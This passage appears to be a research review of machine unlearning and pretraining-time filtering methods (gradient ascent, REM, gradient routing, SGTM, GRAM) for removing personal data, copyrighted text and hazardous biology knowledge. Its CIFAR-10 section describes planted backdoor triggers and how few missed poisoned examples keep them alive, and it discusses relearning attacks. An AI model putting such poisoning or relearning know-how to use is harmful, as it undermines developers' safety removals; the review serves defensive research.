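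Call the listed facts A, the facts left out B and the other authors' facts R. Kim and colleagues subtract the damage to R from the effect on A and on B:

$$E_{\text{target}}\approx\eta\left(\lVert g_A\rVert^2-\langle g_A,g_R\rangle\right),\qquad E_{\text{spread}}\approx\eta\left(\langle g_A,g_B\rangle-\langle g_A,g_R\rangle\right)$$

Suppose a step raises the error by 10 units on A and by 3 on both B and R. The targeted effect is then 7 and the spread is 0, even though the model got worse on B. In the experiment, the targeted effect rose sharply while the spread stayed near zero. The approximation holds only for a single step, so the researchers recalculated it at every step.

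### Padding the request with facts the model never learned

A developer who is unsure what a model knows might list everything that could be relevant. The second forget set shows the cost. With equal numbers of listed facts A and never-seen facts N, the damage to other authors is

$$\Delta L(R)\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_A,g_R\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_N,g_R\rangle$$

and the second term turned out to be much larger than the first. This makes sense, because the model has no stored fact for N to lose. Gradient ascent can only make such an answer less likely by weakening whatever the model uses to write any answer about an author.

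In the table, padding barely changed the score for the listed facts (0.292 compared with 0.312) but lowered the score for answers about the other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. That second drop was smaller, from 0.640 to 0.609, when measured by how much of the correct answer the model reproduces, so the model became less certain without giving much worse answers.

Kim and colleagues also compared three automatic ways to build a forget set without access to the training data. In the resulting sets, 91, 68 and 54 per cent of the facts were ones the model had never been taught, and the error on other authors rose by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively, from a base of 0.45. The order fits their account, but the sets also differ in size and content.

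The best of the three methods is the paper's own. It prompts the model to list everything it can about a person, follows up with more questions, and discards answers that are contradicted when the model answers the same question five more times. The resulting 300 questions matched only 38 per cent of the 400 facts in *TOFU*'s forget set for these authors. Even so, gradient ascent on these 300 questions lowered the model's score on all 400 facts to 0.374, while its score on other authors stayed at 0.847.

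This is hard to reconcile with forgetting that stays within the list. If the unmatched 62 per cent had declined only as much as the other authors' facts, the average could not have dropped below about 0.53. Either forgetting spread to other facts about the same author, or the forget set covers more than the strict count indicates. Kim and colleagues found that the forget set covered part of the answer for more than half of the unmatched facts, which may be enough to explain the result.

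Damage also occurs without padding. *TOFU*'s own forget set contains no padding, and gradient ascent with it lowered the probability of other authors' answers to 0.331, compared with 0.621 for the 300 questions.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | *PrivUn* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Llama, 7 billion parameters |
| Facts | Real personal details, one question template | Varied facts about invented authors |
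| Forget set | A random 5 to 100 per cent of all records | Five of ten facts about each target author |
| Unlisted facts | Mostly about other people | About the same people |
| Knowledge to keep | News articles | The same kind of facts about other authors |
| Measure | Whether the exact detail appears in the answer | Probability of the answer, and overlap with it |

The models probably don't explain the disagreement, because *PrivUn* found the same pattern in an older GPT-2 model. The source of the facts probably doesn't explain it either. When *PrivUn* repeated its test on 424 birth dates and birthplaces from *TOFU*, gradient ascent on a fifth of them cut direct answers from 42 per cent to zero for both listed and unlisted facts.

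The two studies differ most in how they define spread. Most of the unlisted records in *PrivUn* are about people who are not in the forget set. *PrivUn* counts the loss of these records as successful forgetting, while Kim and colleagues use such facts as the baseline and count their loss as damage. *PrivUn* has no similar records that the model was supposed to keep, so it can't show whether the model lost particular records or stopped answering questions with that template. Without their baseline, Kim and colleagues would also have reported spread, since the facts they left out of the forget request fell from 0.996 to 0.624.

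The probabilities in Kim and colleagues' table are averages per token. If the model samples each token, it produces a five-token email address in full about 9 per cent of the time when the probability per token is 0.624, and about 0.3 per cent of the time when it is 0.312. Before unlearning, the figure would have been 98 per cent. On a test for the exact string, both addresses would therefore appear almost completely forgotten.

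So the two studies probably describe the same behaviour. Gradient ascent on some facts makes a model worse at all facts of that form, with little extra loss for unlisted facts about the same person. A developer might welcome the broader loss if everything of that form were dangerous, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment it damaged the model's knowledge of 180 authors it was supposed to remember.

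### Related facts that fade and then stop fading

Neither study used facts that imply one another. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent 12 people with ten private details each and write two facts about each detail. One was the target to be forgotten, such as "John has diabetes." The other was a related fact that suggests the target by common sense, such as "John needs regular insulin." They trained a Llama model on both kinds of fact, then ran gradient ascent on only the targets.

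The model's answers about the related facts also got worse, but after about the eighth of ten passes they stopped getting worse. Wang and colleagues explain both observations geometrically. If v is the change in the weights and the gradients of the two facts have cosine similarity R, the part of v that acts on the related fact has length

$$|v'|=|v|\cdot R$$

At a similarity of 0.3, 30 per cent of the change also acts to remove the related fact. The researchers argue that once the model has unlearned the target fact, the target's gradient no longer points to where that fact was stored, so further unlearning steps no longer affect the related fact.

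Their remedy is to stop training and multiply the whole change by 1 + α. This further lowered scores on both sets of facts and slightly reduced general performance. The benefit shrank as the forget set grew, and was slight or absent when the set covered 10 per cent of the fictitious authors in *TOFU*.

This experiment also lacks a baseline of similar facts that the model should keep, so the early decline may again be general damage. As further evidence that related facts matter, the researchers report that a model that had learned only the targets forgot them more thoroughly than one that had learned both sets. They infer that the second model was deducing the targets. But it had also seen each detail in two forms, and learning a fact in several wordings can by itself make it harder to unlearn.

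### Two sets of questions about one claim

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* left questions, rather than facts, out of the forget request. The researchers had GPT-5 write questions about 170 claims from 76 computer science papers, then split the questions into two sets covering the same claims. After unlearning on the first set with gradient difference, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 94 to 58 per cent on that set, but only from 89 to 88 per cent on the second. Unlearning had changed its answers to particular questions without removing the claims.

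Forgetting did seem to carry over for some papers, often the same ones under every algorithm, and these tended to have fewer citations. The researchers suggest that a little-cited claim appears in fewer places in the training data, so it is easier to remove.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The model missed about 58 of the 536 questions in the second set before any unlearning and about 61 after gradient difference. If any error counts as forgetting, as it seems to here, most of the apparent spillover is questions the model got wrong from the start. Those questions would be the same under every algorithm and would probably be more common for obscure papers.

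In another of the study's experiments, the result depended on the method. With medical claims and a Llama model, using gradient difference to unlearn the first set left accuracy on the second unchanged at 56 per cent, while NPO with a retain set lowered it to 15 per cent. This wider forgetting came with serious damage to the model, whose MMLU score fell from 65 to 47.

### How the choice of examples changes the result

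All of these experiments give the algorithm a ready-made list of what to unlearn. CleanSlate, the benchmark in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), instead starts with a request that a model stop reciting certain songs or books, and someone then has to find the text to unlearn.

This text turns up in unexpected places. Jha and colleagues found stretches of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, and its lyrics also appear online in a code file and a restaurant review, among other places. Some of the words can even be older than the work, as with a recent song that overlapped with a corpus compiled before its release because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

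For each model, they chose 50 works that it could partly recite and built forget sets in several ways. One used a keyword search of the training data, another searched for exact matches, and a third took every passage used in the test. The table gives the average percentage of recitable passages that three models lost. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't refer back to the original model. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget.

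| Forget set | Method | Lost from requested works | Lost from other works | Change in general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Exact matches | SimNPO | 7.9 | 20.6 | −0.4 |
| | UNDIAL | 84.5 | 79.0 | −2.0 |
| | RMU | 34.8 | 44.3 | −17.6 |
| The test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
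| | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

The choice of examples determined whether the models forgot a tenth of the passages or all of them with SimNPO, but it made much less difference with UNDIAL. A developer who tried only SimNPO would have blamed the keyword search for a failure that another algorithm avoids. But the forget sets differed in size, and larger ones meant more training steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of examples from the effect of the amount of training. Pal and colleagues kept the amount of training constant when they found that small samples suffice.

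Even when the forget request used the test passages themselves, the models also lost most of the passages they could recite from works outside the request. Jha and colleagues suggest this happened because the works share supporting text in the training data. It seems at least as likely that the models learned to stop reciting lyrics and prose in general, since most songs share few lines.

Unlearning can also stop a model from reciting a text without removing its knowledge of what the text says. Across six models, SimNPO run on the test passages removed 99.4 per cent of the recitable passages from the requested works, but accuracy on questions about the content of songs and books fell by only 6.5 points. That is a good outcome for a copyright holder, but it would be a failure for hazardous knowledge, because the model could still explain the content.

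### How far hazardous knowledge resembles these stand-ins

Like the people making these requests, developers trying to remove hazardous knowledge have only a partial list of it and can't see what the model has memorized. The material is also scattered, probably more widely than song lyrics, and an exact-match search would miss most of it.

Forget corpora may realistically also be padded with text the model never learned. Zephyr-7B seems to have known only about half of WMDP's biology answers before unlearning, so a forget corpus of specialist papers must contain much that a model of that size never learned. Kim and colleagues measured the damage from such material only with gradient ascent. RMU may suffer less from it, because its forget loss has a floor and doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to the text.

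The facts used as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge are less connected to each other. One person's email address has no bearing on another's, whereas facts about a pathogen share causes, methods and vocabulary. Forgetting can therefore spread between facts about a pathogen in more ways, and the model has more ways to recover a lost fact from related ones. Wang and colleagues' invented patients are the closest match, but each detail about them has only one related fact. The models also learned the Enron records and the invented people in brief extra training, and in Deeb and Roger's experiments facts learned that way were easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

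Asking a model to list what it knows could help a developer find gaps in a forget corpus. This would work only for knowledge the model can and will state, and a safety-trained model would refuse many such questions. Kim and colleagues also limit the method to facts about people and things that can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, and say that procedures may need a different approach.

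## Experiments that vary how much of the unwanted data is found

Any real forget corpus has gaps, so a developer needs to know how large they can be before unlearning fails. Their size depends on the discovery rate, the share of all unwanted training data that someone has found and labelled. The cleanest way to study its effect is to plant the unwanted data in the training set, so that researchers know all of it, and then give the unlearning algorithm only part. So far, researchers have done this mostly with image classifiers and small language models.

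### Planted errors in image classifiers

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, asked how to repair a model after its developer learns that someone tampered with part of the training data. Let S_m be the manipulated examples and S_f the ones the developer has found. The discovery rate is then

$$\alpha=\frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

The task is called corrective unlearning because the repaired model should give correct answers about the affected images, not just stop giving wrong ones.

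The experiments used two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. For the poisoning test, 500 photographs were given a tiny white pattern in the corner and the same class label. A model trained on this data assigns any picture with the pattern to that class. For the confusion test, half of the cats were relabelled as dogs and half of the dogs as cats.

If the developer has found every manipulated photograph, retraining from scratch without them works best. But in the poisoning test, retraining did not help when less than 80 per cent of the poisoned photographs had been found. About 100 of them, or 0.2 per cent of the training data, were enough to preserve the false association. In the confusion test, retraining helped steadily more as more of the manipulated photographs were found.

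Retraining is perfect untraining, but it fails here, as in the example with 300 documents, because redundant copies stay in the training data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that retraining is no longer the gold standard when some of the manipulated data stays in the retain set. Most of the other methods that Goel and colleagues tried also train on the remaining data, so they too did badly at removing the poison.

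The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that matter much more for the found examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the effect of the poison even when only 10 per cent of the poisoned examples had been found. However, it lowered the model's accuracy on other images by about nine points, and it did not help with the cats and dogs.

Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the two errors are stored. In the poisoned model, a few weights were up to 800 times as important for the found examples as for the rest, so SSD had a clear target. In the confused model, this ratio stayed below 200 for every weight, and the error seems to have been spread over many weights. The SSD results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the method's settings separately for each discovery rate and found that it is very sensitive to them.

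The share of poisoned data that must be found can depend on the task. SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the found examples, worked well on CIFAR-10 only when most of the poisoned photographs had been found. It did well at much lower discovery rates on tissue scans labeled either cancer or no cancer, because with only two labels, a model pushed away from the wrong one can only move to the right one.

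### Regularity, the second axis

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) argue that the discovery rate alone can't explain such results. They add a second axis, regularity, which is how much the unwanted examples resemble one another. Photographs with random wrong labels have low regularity because the errors are unrelated. Photographs of cats and dogs with their labels swapped are in the middle. Poisoned photographs have high regularity because they share one pattern and one label.

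To put a number on this, they suggest an existing measure called the consistency score. In simplified form it is

$$C(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\Pr[f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y]\big]$$

where D is a random subset of the corrupted data and f is a model trained without the example (x, y). The score is high if other corrupted examples are enough to teach the model the wrong label y for the image x. It is close to the second term of the memorization score, so a highly regular example has little self-influence.

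Schoepf and colleagues tested three kinds of corruption at ten discovery rates, with 10 to 100 per cent of the corrupted data found. Each family of older methods worked for some combinations of corruption type and discovery rate and failed for the others.

| Approach | Where it works | Where it fails | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or further training on the remaining data | Complete discovery | Partial discovery, most abruptly for the poison | The missed examples teach the error again |
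| Shrinking the responsible weights (Potion, a successor to SSD) | The poison, even at low discovery rates | Random wrong labels | No small group of weights stores them, so the method damages the whole model |
| Storing individual peculiarities separately during training (example-tied dropout) | Random wrong labels, with no discovery needed | The poison | The model learns a shared pattern as general knowledge |
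| Gradient ascent on the found examples | The poison | Random wrong labels | The errors are probably spread over many weights |

The more regular the unwanted data is, the more suddenly retraining fails as the developer misses more of it. If a missed photograph has a random wrong label, the model will get that photograph wrong and little else. But a few missed poisoned photographs are enough for the model to relearn their pattern and apply it to every picture that contains it, including those the developer found.

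Hazardous knowledge probably varies widely in how regular it is. A technique described in hundreds of papers is highly regular, and missing a handful of those papers could bring it back. A laboratory detail that appears in one obscure report is irregular. Missing that report doesn't restore anything else, but the detail stays in the model unless forgetting spreads to it. A developer who doesn't know the mix of regular and irregular knowledge can't confidently choose a method from the table.

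### How REM works

REM is intended to handle the full range of cases. It is designed for remaining data that contain undiscovered errors, and its four steps aim to control where in the network the model relearns them.

1. Expand. Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. Remove. Apply NPO to the found examples alone, until the original part of the network gives their wrong labels less than 20 per cent of the time. This step uses none of the remaining data, so it can't bring the missed errors back, but it does harm the model's general accuracy.
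3. Repair and redirect. Train the enlarged network on all of the data. Every example uses all of the original neurons plus its own random selection of the new ones, except that the found examples all share one selection. This shared selection becomes a channel for the corruption. NPO keeps running on the original part so that the errors don't return there.
4. Drop. Delete the new neurons.

The hope is that training on the missed examples will also store their content in the new neurons, because the original neurons no longer hold it.

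Schoepf and colleagues scored each method by multiplying accuracy on the corrupted images (judged by their correct labels) by accuracy on clean test images. The table gives the average over all ten discovery rates and all three kinds of corruption, for 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| REM | 73.4 |
| NPO | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.5 |
| Retraining from scratch | 48.5 |
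| SCRUB | 42.7 |
| Potion | 36.2 |
| No unlearning | 31.7 |

When half of the poisoned data had been found, REM reduced the share of poisoned photographs given the attacker's label from 99 per cent to about 10 per cent, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. When the data instead had random wrong labels and half of those had been found, REM restored the correct label for 75 to 77 per cent of the photographs, and accuracy on clean images was about 89 per cent.

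These averages depend on the set-up. They come from a network with half the usual capacity, which memorizes fewer random errors. At full capacity, REM scored 59.7, still well ahead of NPO at 47.2. The ranking below REM is also unstable, since Potion scored 67.7 in a smaller set of runs in the paper's appendix. REM also beat the alternatives by about six points on each of two other image datasets.

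Schoepf and colleagues tested only image classifiers, though they expect the method to carry over to language models. It needs access to the full training data and took about 11 per cent as long as the original training. For a large language model, that would be far more computation than the few hundred batches that RMU uses.

### Gradient routing and the word "California"

Redirection can also happen during the original training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to decide which part of a network learns from which data. Normally, the training algorithm works backwards from a prediction error to calculate how every weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the example:

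$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here L is the error, v is one point in the network, and the sum runs over the points u that take input from v. The signal passes as usual if α is 1 and stops if α is 0. The model still uses the whole network to make predictions, and the mask affects only what it learns from them.

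In their clearest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters on ordinary web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the learning signal in layers 6 to 18 pass through only the first number in the model's activations. They did not restrict the signal for any other word.

After training, the tokens the model associated most strongly with that number were "California" and its spelling variants, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los". Labeling a single word had led the model to associate a group of related words with the same number. Adding a constant to this number made the model write about California.

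Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose a three-step explanation. First, routing some examples to a region creates features there that are also useful for related examples. The model then uses those features to predict the related examples, even when they are unlabelled. Because the features already reduce the error, training does little to teach the same thing to the rest of the model.

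If this is right, a developer can reserve part of a network for hazardous knowledge, label only some of the hazardous documents, and let the reserved part absorb much of the knowledge in the unlabelled ones. Deleting that part would then remove more knowledge than the labelled documents contain. The California experiment doesn't establish this by itself, because the list shows which words became associated with the number but not how much information about California the rest of the network also stored.

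### Partly labelled stories and twenty virology words

Cloud and colleagues tested removal by training a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They varied the share of forget stories that carried a label and treated the rest as ordinary stories. They added neurons to some layers and routed the training updates from selected words in the labelled stories to those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

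Whenever some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 forget stories. When every story was labelled, filtering was the most robust. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the effect grew as the researchers routed more data.

A comparison with DEMix, an older design, supports the idea of absorption. DEMix also gives the forget stories their own module, but only one module is active at a time, so unlabelled forget stories never pass through it. Deleting the DEMix module didn't remove the knowledge at all unless every forget story had a label. Absorption evidently requires the reserved part to be active when the model processes unlabelled text.

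They then tried hazardous biology in a model with 700 million parameters, routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's biology documents (by 1.69). The researchers trained the model on web text for 32 steps to repair it, then attacked it by retraining it on two of the biology documents. After this, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the biology figure (0.17), so the effect reached beyond the listed words. However, the effect was modest, and retraining on two documents is a weak attack.

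### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic. The experiments reserved one of 32 attention heads (which move information between words) and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 units in the layer's other main component.

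The developer then sorts the training data into three groups, each of which is used to train different weights: text the developer is confident is on the unwanted topic, text the developer is confident is not, and everything else.

| Training text | What happens during the prediction | Reserved weights change? | Other weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network takes part | Yes | No |
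| Unlabelled | The whole network takes part | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as harmless | The reserved weights are set to zero | No | Yes |

The developer uses the text labelled harmless to train the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets all the reserved weights to zero.

The older version of gradient routing blocked the learning signal partway through the network, which distorted how the unblocked weights learned. It also let unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM calculates all the weight changes normally, then discards those that unwanted text would make outside the reserved part. In direct comparisons, SGTM removed more of the unwanted knowledge and did less damage to other knowledge.

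### Spanish stories that nobody labelled

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and the same stories translated into Spanish. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. Because they had made the translations themselves, they knew the true label of every story and could choose how many Spanish stories to hide in the unlabelled group.

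For comparison, they filtered the training data, deleting the labelled Spanish stories and training on everything else. Filtering quickly lost its effect when even a small share of the Spanish was missed. One per cent of the Spanish text is about 7 million tokens, which must be enough to learn a good deal of simple Spanish. SGTM's effect declined much more slowly.

When 99 per cent of the Spanish data was found, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish ability as a perfect filter. The SGTM model's English was slightly worse than that of the model whose filter had missed 1 per cent, and about equal to that model's English after 80 per cent of its training. But at any given level of English, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model.

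To measure how much the missed stories taught the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues define leakage. They train ordinary models on all of the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and find the amount that produces the same error on Spanish as the SGTM model has after deletion. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of Spanish that SGTM read without labels. At a discovery rate of 80 per cent, the SGTM model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000:

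$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0067$$

A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The Spanish stories contain about 718 million tokens, so a filter would have to find about 99.87 per cent of them to do as well as SGTM did with 80 per cent.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 at discovery rates of 60 per cent or more. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and the larger models leaked less at every discovery rate. The trend is encouraging, but the sizes span only a factor of eight. The larger models also trained on more text, so longer training may explain the trend as much as size does.

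The leakage figures may also be somewhat too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to certain words, which raises the measured error without any real loss of knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their other experiments by adjusting the model's output scores, but they omitted the correction here to simplify the comparison between sizes.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly, by measuring how strongly unlabelled stories would change each part of the trained network. Spanish stories would change the reserved weights much more than English ones would, as expected if absorption occurs. But both languages would change the other weights by similar amounts. If only size mattered, those weights should have learned a lot from the missed Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes also matters, but they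 did not measure it.

A classifier can also mislabel harmless text as unwanted. Across the full range of both kinds of error, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish stories. In most of these cases, the model's English was worse after SGTM than after filtering.

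### Biology in Wikipedia

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. The articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Many other articles, such as those on medicine, also contain biology, so some of the unwanted material was unlabelled. Because nobody knows how much, the experiment's discovery rate is unknown.

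Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters, a weak one that deleted only the biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment. They expressed the results as a compute penalty, meaning how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. A model with a 99 per cent penalty on biology predicts biology articles only as well as an ordinary model does after 1 per cent of its training.

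| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million tokens |
| RMU | | | | 13 million tokens |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the training time they saved went to other subjects. SGTM made training on general knowledge about 6 per cent less efficient. At any given error on general knowledge or on neighbouring subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. (Removing articles about warfare gave similar results.) But the 38 per cent penalty is substantial, so a developer who cares a lot about medicine and chemistry might prefer the weak filter.

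For the last column, the researchers trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. One model's token count isn't enough to tell whether the knowledge was still in its weights, but comparing the counts helps. Models that had never trained on the labelled biology needed 85 to 92 million tokens, while the RMU model needed only 13 million, so it must have kept much of its earlier knowledge. SGTM needed 92 million, about what one would expect from a model that had hardly learned biology.

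Part of SGTM's resistance to relearning might come from its slightly worse general knowledge, which would slow any kind of learning. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's, and repeated the test. SGTM then relearned biology in about the same time as the weakly filtered model, but it recovered faster at the start, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the biology had been removed only superficially.

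The SGTM model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85 per cent. Much of the apparent removal therefore happened because the labelled articles could train only a tiny part of the network, so the model never learned them well. With a larger reserved part and looser masking, the penalty rose from 30 per cent before deletion to 88 per cent after it, which is better evidence that deletion can remove knowledge the model had.

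### Does a missed document matter more in a larger model?

Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to become less reliable as models grow. They cite poisoning research which found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same is true of documents containing hazardous facts, a filter must catch a larger share of them as datasets grow.

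*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering out medical text became more effective with scale. With filtering, its largest models needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine. It also found that filtering can work with noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining.

These findings may be compatible because a planted behaviour is a single pattern that a model can learn from a few hundred examples, while medicine consists of a great many separate facts, and a model learns only a few of them from each document the filter misses. If this explanation is right, a filter that misses a little hazardous data would work well against an attacker who needs knowledge of a whole field, but might fail completely against one who needs a specific technique.

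Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far with missing labels, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate small module to each layer for each sensitive subject, so that a developer can switch subjects on and off for different users. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in an uncommon programming language. In one experiment, they removed the labels from half of all the data. When text is unlabelled, GRAM activates and updates every module.

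The compute ratio measures how far through training an ordinary model was when it had the same error as the model being tested. With half the labels missing, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. A third method, which trains a filtered model and then adds each subject in a detachable set of weights, also scored 0.85 because, like filtering, it treats unlabelled text as harmless.

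GRAM kept its advantage in a model three times the size of the Wikipedia one, and on more relevant subjects. Still, 0.60 means that the model predicts such papers as well as an ordinary model does three-fifths of the way through training. Some of this ability is unavoidable because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, but 0.60 is far from the Wikipedia figures. Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, in which GRAM removed about as much as filtering did. Those runs had complete labels, so they don't show whether absorption gets stronger with model size. They suggest absorption as the likely reason for GRAM's advantage but have not tested this directly.

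### Random gaps and systematic ones

In all of these experiments with a known discovery rate, the researchers hid examples at random. Goel and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer carefully inspects a random sample of the data, so the errors found there represent the rest. But a search for hazardous documents misses some kinds more than others. A keyword search misses documents that use other words, and a classifier misses those unlike its training examples. The missed documents are therefore the ones that least resemble the found ones, which should make them harder for a reserved part of the network to absorb. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind as an open question.

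The tests with "California" and the 20 virology tokens come closer to a biased search, because they labelled only a few obvious words. Absorption reached related words in both tests, but neither measured how much knowledge came from documents that a search would have missed.

The topics are also broad and easy to recognize. Almost every word of a Spanish story identifies it as Spanish, and a biology article is full of biological terms. But the dangerous part of virology shares nearly all of its vocabulary with the harmless part, so a reserved region might absorb both or neither. SGTM's losses in medicine and chemistry suggest that absorbing both is a real risk.

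Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM also require training a model from scratch. A developer has to choose the unwanted topics before pretraining begins, so if someone recognizes a new hazard a year later, the model has no part reserved for it that can be deleted. Only a method like REM would help with a model that already exists, and nobody seems to have shown that it works on language. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation between modules.

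Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so they measured how well the models predict text about the topic. Roland and colleagues also rely on prediction error. A model can predict biology articles badly on average and still have learned a particular fact from an unlabelled document. To test for this, researchers would have to plant specific facts only in the unlabelled documents, delete the reserved part of the model, and ask the model about those facts.
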